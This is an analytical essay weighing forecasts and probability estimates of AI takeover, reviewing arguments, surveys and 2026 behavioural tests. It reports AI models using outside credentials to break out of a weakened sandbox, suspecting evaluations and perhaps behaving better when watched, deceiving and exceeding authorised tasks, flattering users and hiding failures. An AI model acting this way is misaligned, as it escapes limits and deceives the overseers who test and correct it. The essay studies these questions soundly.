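This objection is partly right. Under probability theory, Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat bad behaviour as much stronger evidence than good behaviour, but they can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and expects it to misbehave in a certain test with a probability of 6% if it has them and 2% if it doesn't. Misbehaviour would raise their estimate from 50% to 75%, since 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. Good behaviour would lower it from 50% to only 49%, since 94/(94 + 98)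 ≈ 0.49.

Small reassurances can also add up. After 100 independent tests with good results, the probability in this example would fall to about 1.5%. But a model with dangerous goals might behave well whenever it was too weak to succeed or suspected that someone was watching. It would then pass all 100 tests for the same reason, so the tests would not be independent. The dispute is mostly about whether models behave well today for reasons that will last.

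Barnett and colleagues also deny that the six examples reveal alien motives. They think a theory of "human drives" fits the examples better, since Hitler was human and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. That theory is just as flexible, though, because almost any misdeed has a human precedent. Human motives also would not make a powerful AI safe, since people have often seized power by force. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept morally similar AIs.

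Their objection to the evolution analogy is better. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks charging interest is immoral. The child will predictably come to agree. This supports the view that a model's behavior closely reflects what developers reward, but developers can still reward the wrong thing. For example, a company that rewards answers users like may unintentionally train a model to flatter them.

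### Predicting what nobody has seen

A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to counting only empirical evidence. Scientists make well-supported predictions about events nobody has seen. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years.

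These predictions relied on theories that had already passed many tests on other matters. A prediction of takeover could likewise be scientific before any takeover happened, but it would need a comparably tested theory, and researchers have no such theory of how goals form in neural networks.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no one can run the decisive test in advance. They describe a gap between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

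Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

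Gradual progress would give developers many more chances to learn, which is a strong reason to doubt that they get only one try. Gradual progress helps less with a problem that appears only when an AI has enough power to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with imaginary dragons that obey their keepers until fully grown and then kill them, even if the dragons grew slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. But researchers can study the question in AI by checking whether a model behaves differently when it has more access or believes that nobody is watching.

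### Assumptions in the academic literature

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar criticism of academic research. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024 and analysed 81 papers on existential risk from AI. In their view, the futures in these papers "can neither be proven or disproven", so readers can judge only how plausible they are. They looked for the unstated assumptions that make these futures seem plausible, and the table lists the main ones.

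| Assumption that Bareis and colleagues identify | Does a forecast of takeover need it? |
|---|---|
| AI competes with humans, and success at games and benchmarks shows general ability | No, but it needs evidence about the abilities a takeover would use |
| More computing power will produce consciousness, sentience or autonomy | Not consciousness or sentience, but the AI must be able to act without instructions at each step |
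| Researchers can calculate the probability and timing of future events | No, but anyone who gives a number has to justify it |
| AI may pass beyond human control suddenly | No, since people could hand over control gradually |
| AI develops independently of economic, material and political conditions | No, and shortages of chips, electricity or money could delay a takeover |

The last assumption damages the papers most. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of them discussed the investment, chips, data centres or politics on which AI depends. If a forecast leaves these out, readers cannot use it to work out what might slow AI down, and so cannot work out what slow progress would imply.

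The point about consciousness affects fewer forecasts, because a system wouldn't need to feel anything to be dangerous. Bareis and colleagues themselves quote a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung that describes dangerous systems by their skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and science.

They also acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and their sample excludes them. "AI 2027", for example, includes predictions about giant data centres, company revenues and a race with China. Their search predates most of the behavioural tests of 2025 and 2026.

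Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence shows only that papers relying on unexamined assumptions have failed to establish that a takeover is plausible. It could still be plausible. They also advise readers to ask whether writers have a financial, political or personal interest in drawing attention to AI. The same question applies to people with an interest in playing down the danger, including the founders of Mechanize. Such an interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

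### Claims that can fail before a takeover

Most arguments for takeover risk include claims about systems that already exist or will exist soon. Evidence could disprove any of the claims in the table before a superintelligence exists.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities keep rising | Scores on hard and varied tasks stay flat for two years while spending on AI grows |
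| AI increasingly speeds up AI research | Progress returns to its earlier pace while AI does a growing share of the research |
| Models deceive people or exceed their authority in tests | The rates fall close to zero in one model after another, even in tests that resemble ordinary use |
| Good behaviour in tests may not last outside them | Models behave equally well when they suspect a test and when they don't, and with more access as well as less |
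| Developers can't reliably correct bad behaviour | Corrections hold in new situations and survive attempts by outside examiners to find failures |

The two-year limit is only an example, but forecasters need to choose some limit in advance. Similarly, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 precisely enough to be falsified, then gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to add others that would come due sooner.

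Some of these claims matter more than others. If AI capabilities stopped rising, that would undermine most forecasts of takeover, at least for a while. Even if capabilities keep rising, the forecasts still need evidence about what AI systems will do with them, and the best available evidence comes from tests of behaviour.

### The behavioural tests of 2026

Anthropic tested whether its models would stay inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a program. It weakened the sandbox so that a model could reach things outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

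The fall from 39% to 3.1% is what Barnett and colleagues would predict. Developers found a problem and later models had much less of it. Someone who fears a takeover can answer that 3.1% still means about 31 violations in every 1,000 such situations, and that companies run far more than 1,000 agents. But a model that takes a password to finish its task isn't necessarily seeking power, so even the 39% rate is weak evidence of an ambition to take over.

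Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Better test detection alone could produce the whole improvement from Mythos 5, which broke the rules in 39% of scenarios, to Mythos 5.2, which broke them in 3.1%. If a model broke the rules in 39% of scenarios when it didn't suspect a test and never when it did, and it suspected a test 92% of the time, its overall rate would be 8% × 39% ≈ 3.1%.

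There is no evidence that this happened. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model may consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Opus 5.5 also had a rate of about 3% although it voiced suspicion less often, which is some evidence for a real improvement. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare how often a model breaks the rules when it mentions a possible test and when it doesn't. They could also make the tests harder to tell from ordinary work. If the rate stayed near 3% on those tests, the case for a real improvement would be much stronger, but if it rose towards 39%, the low score would be misleading.

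In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

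People who fear a takeover can point out that a newer model behaved worse, so behaviour does not automatically improve from one version to the next. Their critics can point out that testing caught the problem and the company held the model back, which is how iterative development should work. Both are right, because the first point concerns the model and the second concerns the safeguards. The episode doesn't show how many similar problems the tests miss, and the safeguard worked only because the company chose to act on the results.

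After a test, either side can easily explain any such result in a way that fits its view. People who expect takeover can attribute fewer violations to better hiding and treat more violations as a sign of danger, while people who doubt it can take fewer violations as evidence that training works and more as evidence that testing works. Each side could avoid this by stating before a test how much each possible result would change its estimate of the probability of takeover.

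### Pinker's forecasts

Sceptics also make forecasts, which should meet the same standard. Alexander wrote to Pinker that "at each GPT level" Pinker seemed to have thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent, citing remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023.

Alexander presents the 2019 remark as an image, with no link to the original, so it is the hardest to check. He does link to the 2022 remark, which comes from Pinker's exchange with Aaronson. Asked whether each larger GPT model would avoid the blunders of the one before, Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", mainly because he thought the models lacked a model of the world. Later versions did stop making blunders like the trophy error, so his doubt was wrong. But he had not made a firm prediction, and on Aaronson's page he also admitted that the abilities of large networks had already refuted his intuitions.

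Alexander's source for 2023 is a Harvard Gazette interview (2023), edited for clarity and length, about whether ChatGPT might replace human writers. In the words Alexander quotes, Pinker doubts that AI will improve "exponentially", but someone with that doubt can still expect AI to improve. The doubt also looks wrong so far by at least one measure, since METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Alexander is therefore right that Pinker repeatedly expected too little, but he exaggerates when he suggests that Pinker expected no progress.

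Pinker's broader position is harder to test. In 2022 he wrote that even if larger models avoided the old blunders, this would not show that they were approaching artificial general intelligence, a concept he considers meaningless. If the concept is meaningless, no test result could show that a machine had it. His critics could fairly call this claim untestable, as Barnett and colleagues do with Yudkowsky and Soares's claims.

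His forecast of "better and better gadgets" rather than one general algorithm is easier to test. He suggested building the best possible translator, driver or predictor of protein folding, and asked who would care whether the driver could also babysit. Since then, general-purpose models have learned to translate, write software, prove theorems and help design proteins. None of them can do everything, but the most capable AI has become much more general than he predicted.

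Like Pinker, many forecasters expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and Todd says his own forecasts were also too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

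Some sceptics make more precise forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a response to "AI 2027", predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving" or have fully automated AI research. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic already counts somewhat against the prediction about self-improvement, depending on what "meaningfully" means. The prediction about full automation is clearer, and nobody has refuted it.

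### The record of "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were making "concrete predictions" so that people could later judge who was right. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published an earlier scenario in 2021, in which he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, broad export controls on AI chips, and models that reason in written steps.

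Many readers took the title as a confident forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

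In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
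| OpenAI's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories gives about 65%, but the mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%. The team preferred categories because nearly half the individual predictions were about computing power. An error in a published graph also affected the grade for time horizons, which advanced at 66% of the pace the graph showed but 104% of the pace the team's model implied. Even so, few other AI forecasters have published as many checkable predictions or graded them as openly.

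The team's predicted dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have given over the years.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
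| April 2025, when the scenario appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Within nine months of publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. The dates then began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly.

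The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather use it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

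Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated a total speed-up of 1.9 times and guessed that AI caused 80% of the increase, which means that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). This was five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's effect between 1.2 and 2.6 times by the same calculation, so a large change in the forecast depends on an uncertain number.

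The team's own model also failed to predict the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and look for the reason, but reach no firm conclusion. Their forecasts are therefore falsifiable, and they do revise them in response to evidence. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but these dates have swung by several years within 18 months, so none of them deserves much confidence.

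By the end of 2027, either the November forecast or the sceptical prediction that AI research won't be fully automated will probably have failed. Lifland and colleagues make an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is reasonable, but the test would be fairer if they said in advance what would count as such a slowdown.

### From capability to takeover

Correctly forecasting AI's capabilities would not show that a forecast of takeover is correct. Suppose someone thinks a takeover would follow in 30% of the cases where AI becomes extremely powerful. If new evidence raises their probability of such AI from 50% to 95%, their probability of a takeover by this route rises from 15% to 28.5%. More evidence about capability cannot raise it above 30%, because the 30% depends on the goals of AI systems and people's ability to stop them.

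"AI 2027" has two endings that start from roughly the same premises. In the "race" ending, written first, the AI kills almost everyone, while the later "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. All of the scenario's predictions about benchmarks, revenue and chips before the endings diverge could therefore come true without showing which ending to expect.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to choose what it thought most likely for the major questions, including misalignment, and then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. He calls the AI's goals "very hard to predict" and says the team forced itself to choose some. But those goals largely determine whether a powerful system would try to take over.

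The scenario did include a few predictions about behaviour in 2025. It described a model that often tells researchers what they want to hear and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it has failed at a task. It also predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The authors name Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted it. If it counts, the scenario was too optimistic about behaviour in 2025, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred.

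A forecaster who is right about AI capability deserves more attention on related questions, since the same knowledge may help with both. But the track record of "AI 2027" so far comes mostly from measures that thousands of engineers were trying to improve. Forecasting whether an AI would use its abilities against people is a different kind of task. To build a track record on that, forecasters would have to predict how models behave with more access and less supervision, and publish those predictions before anyone ran the tests.

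## How probabilities of takeover are produced

No forecaster has a track record of predicting takeovers, but researchers still estimate the risk. Some multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, or of each safeguard failing. Others start from how often similar events have happened, or ask experts for their judgement. The estimates range from far below 1% to about 80%, partly because the methods differ and partly because the estimates cover different events and periods.

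### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, with or without extinction. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

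| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands what power is useful for, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
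| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.4% after the fifth step is in effect Carlsmith's probability of a takeover by this route. He gave the third step only 40%, partly because developers may be able to train visible power-seeking out of their systems and because he expected testing to reveal many problems. He also gave the fifth step 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of losing control of the world, and people might respond in time.

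Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable. When he entered low and high values for every step, the final probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Reviewers who worked through the same six steps reached final probabilities that differed by a factor of about a million.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that people will build such systems can't fully explain the increase, because even if the first two steps were certain, the other four would give only 9.9% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). He had probably also become more pessimistic about the later steps, which concern the goals of AI systems and people's ability to stop them.

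### Do long chains understate the risk?

Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which a forecaster makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every added step lowers the final probability. Someone who gives each step 80% gets 26% with six steps and 7% with twelve, even if both versions describe the same event.

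Forecasters may also forget to assume, when estimating a later step, that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose one step has a 50% chance, and a second is 90% likely if the first happens and 10% likely if it doesn't. The second step then has a 50% chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. The correct chance that both steps happen is 50% × 90%, or 45%.

Carlsmith knew of both problems, so he redid the calculation with three steps instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He adds that merging steps can also mislead, because a forecaster who considers a long story all at once may not notice how many things have to happen.

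A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. People might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives of the second step. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) deals with this by adding routes together. In its formula, p₁ is the chance that people develop transformative AI and p₂ the chance that the AI then takes over. Two further failures, with probabilities p₃ and p₄, can each turn the takeover into doom:

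p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route alone gives 12.5% and the two together give 18.75%.

Carlsmith's chain may also overstate the risk. If he overlooked some way people could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster, his 40% for the fifth step is too high. The whole argument strikes Carlsmith himself as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this kind usually turn out wrong in ways nobody discussed. He also notes that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are unusually worried about it.

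Multiplication is still a valid method, because if each step's probability is correct given the steps before it, the product is correct however many steps there are. The number of steps matters only because it affects the mistakes people make, which can make the product too high or too low.

### Multiplying the failures of safeguards

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. They take the four survival stories in order and multiply the chances that each fails, given that the previous ones have failed. The result is the probability of destruction within a few thousand years, where destruction again includes near-extinction and loss of autonomy. They calculate it for five imaginary people, whose beliefs about the success of each story appear in the table.

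| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does. Over four layers, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of succeeding. It lists the resulting chance of destruction as 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

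These people are invented, so the table shows only how beliefs about the stories combine. Cappelen and colleagues argue from the difficulties facing each story that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. For instance, someone who gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance of ever existing can keep the total below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success. That is high, but someone who expects thousands of engineers to keep working on a problem might sincerely believe it, and the arithmetic can't show that they are wrong.

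*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) objects that the four stories may not cover every scenario. For example, many superhuman systems might have bad goals, but none could take over because the others would stop it. Dung argues that no human has yet destroyed humanity for a similar reason, since no individual can do it and a large group would find it hard to coordinate on it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this outcome as an unusual form of oversight, but Dung replies that a category helps only if the forecaster was thinking of the scenario when choosing the probability. Adding a catch-all story doesn't help either, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

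Dung concludes that the method gives an upper bound, while a chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower one. If all six of Carlsmith's steps happen, a catastrophe follows, so a catastrophe is at least as likely as the six steps together. Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail, so destruction is at most as likely as those four failures together. Dung recommends using both methods, since a lower bound above the upper one would reveal a mistake.

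This works only if both calculations concern the same event. We can't put the probability between Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25%, because Carlsmith's figure runs to 2070 and the other covers several thousand years. The bounds also hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right.

In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their result is an upper bound and accept rival AI systems as a fifth survival story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. Suppose you list the reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. You may have left something out, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason will very probably be on your list.

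The analogy assumes knowledge we don't have. People know why friends miss parties because they have often seen it happen, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superintelligence. The effect of an extra story depends on how likely it is to work when the others fail. A fifth story with a 20% chance would lower the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 5%, and one with a 50% chance would lower it to 3.1%.

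Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting rival AI systems to improve humanity's chance of survival. Suppose that 40% of superintelligent systems would be aligned with people. If there is only one system, people have a 40% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned ones might secure about 40% of the world's resources, and people would survive. But the systems might fight instead, the aligned ones might be weaker, and destroying humanity might be easy even if some systems defended it.

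### Starting from past frequencies

Weather forecasters and insurers begin by counting how often an event happened in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* applies this approach to superhuman AI. It estimates that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources. The second range is not a probability of takeover, since an AI could control a fifth of the world's resources while people kept the rest.

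The choice of class has an enormous effect on the extinction estimate.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
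| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Someone who thinks of AI as a new species will start with a substantial risk, while someone who thinks of it as one more alleged threat to humanity will start close to zero. Threats such as asteroids don't plan, so they may be a poor guide to something that does. The comparison with a new species leaves out that people design AI.

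Even within a class, the estimate depends on how one counts cases. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard rule that gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. Seven harmless cases give about 6%, while 81 give about 0.6%. Counting "weapons" as one case instead of listing gunpowder, dynamite and poison gas separately can therefore change the answer tenfold. Freitas-Groff counted both ways and got estimates from 0.61% to 6.33%.

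Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. For instance, most of the classes don't support odds of doom above 50%, so anyone who gives a figure that high needs specific evidence about AI, not just a general sense that new and powerful things are dangerous. Freitas-Groff offers the estimates only as a rough starting point to adjust with such evidence.

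### Surveys and tournaments

Researchers can also collect many people's judgements. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think it was the best exercise of its kind up to that time, although they reject its estimates.

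| Who answered | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | The same | None given | More than half gave at least 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

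The 2023 figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), which quotes the question. The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The 2024 result comes from Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which adds that 72% of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The typical answer seems to have risen from 5% to at least 10% in a year, but it isn't clear how much opinion changed, because the 2023 survey used several wordings of the question across its 2,778 participants.

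Results also depend on who answers. When the Harvard researchers asked people at a public event on AI risk a similar question before it began, the average answer was 50.5%. People who attend such events are likely to be worried already. A milder form of the same problem could affect the surveys of AI researchers if those with strong views are more likely to reply. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a serious limitation. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who has led all four surveys answers that misconceptions about the methods have led people to underestimate how robust they are.

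Comparing medians understates how far apart the tournament's experts and superforecasters were. A quarter of the AI experts gave probabilities of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave probabilities too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and cash incentives for persuading others. The two groups agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether powerful AI would be deadly.

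Todd found that superforecasters also underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, but correcting for that might not close the gap. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100. Raising that chance to 100% would raise the estimate only to 0.95%.

Individuals' figures are even harder to compare. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo thinks AI has about an 80% chance of killing everyone, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano has spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom "shortly after" AI reaches the human level. Christiano's figure assumes human-level AI. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This is much more alarming than Carlsmith's similar-sounding revised figure,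 which covers almost fifty years and includes catastrophes that people survive.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of existential risk from AI is reliable enough to guide public policy. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a tested theory or good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here.

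Insurers can use past frequencies to estimate the probability of a car accident because past accidents resemble future ones. Philip Tetlock, who developed the idea of superforecasting, defends using frequencies even for events that look unique. Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but a forecaster could still compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI is too unlike past events for such comparisons to be useful. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

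Theory can sometimes replace observed frequencies. No one has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate how often a huge one will hit. Researchers have no comparable law for technological progress or politics. Carlsmith's chain is laid out as a deduction, but the probability at each step is his own judgement.

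The remaining source of these probabilities is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Superforecasters have excellent records on elections and wars, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different one. If someone with such a record announced that aliens would land within a year, the record alone would not convince anyone.

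They add that nobody could tell from a track record that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

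This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore show who exaggerates small risks. The better objection is that skill in such a tournament may not carry over to judging the risk from AI.

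Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. These are good reasons to suspect bias in the surveys, though the number of respondents doesn't show how large it is. Their argument from the logarithmic scoring rule is weaker. The rule infinitely penalizes anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so they infer that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of their range. But statisticians designed the rule so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

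### Deciding without an agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on any of these details. They argue that a government has to justify a restriction to the people it harms, and that a number a forecaster can't explain is not a justification. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would harm companies and researchers who now benefit from open models. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies and individuals using forecasts for their own decisions.

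Defenders of subjective probability reply that governments have to decide anyway. Carlsmith writes that when people try to influence the future, their actions often express "bets" about it, even if they never make a forecast. He prefers a number to a phrase like "significant risk" because other people can see exactly what he thinks and say where they disagree. His six steps make this easier, since someone who rejects his total can point to the step they would change.

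A decision can imply a probability that no official has stated. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. Suppose also that a government values avoiding extinction at $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output, which is surely too low. If the chance of extinction is p, the rule's expected benefit is 0.1 × p × $100 trillion, which exceeds the cost when p is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if p were below 0.1%.

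A government could refuse for other reasons, such as doubting that the rule would work or thinking it an unacceptable limit on freedom, so one can't always infer a probability from its decision. But a government that objects only to the number hasn't avoided the question, because doing nothing is also a choice that could turn out badly.

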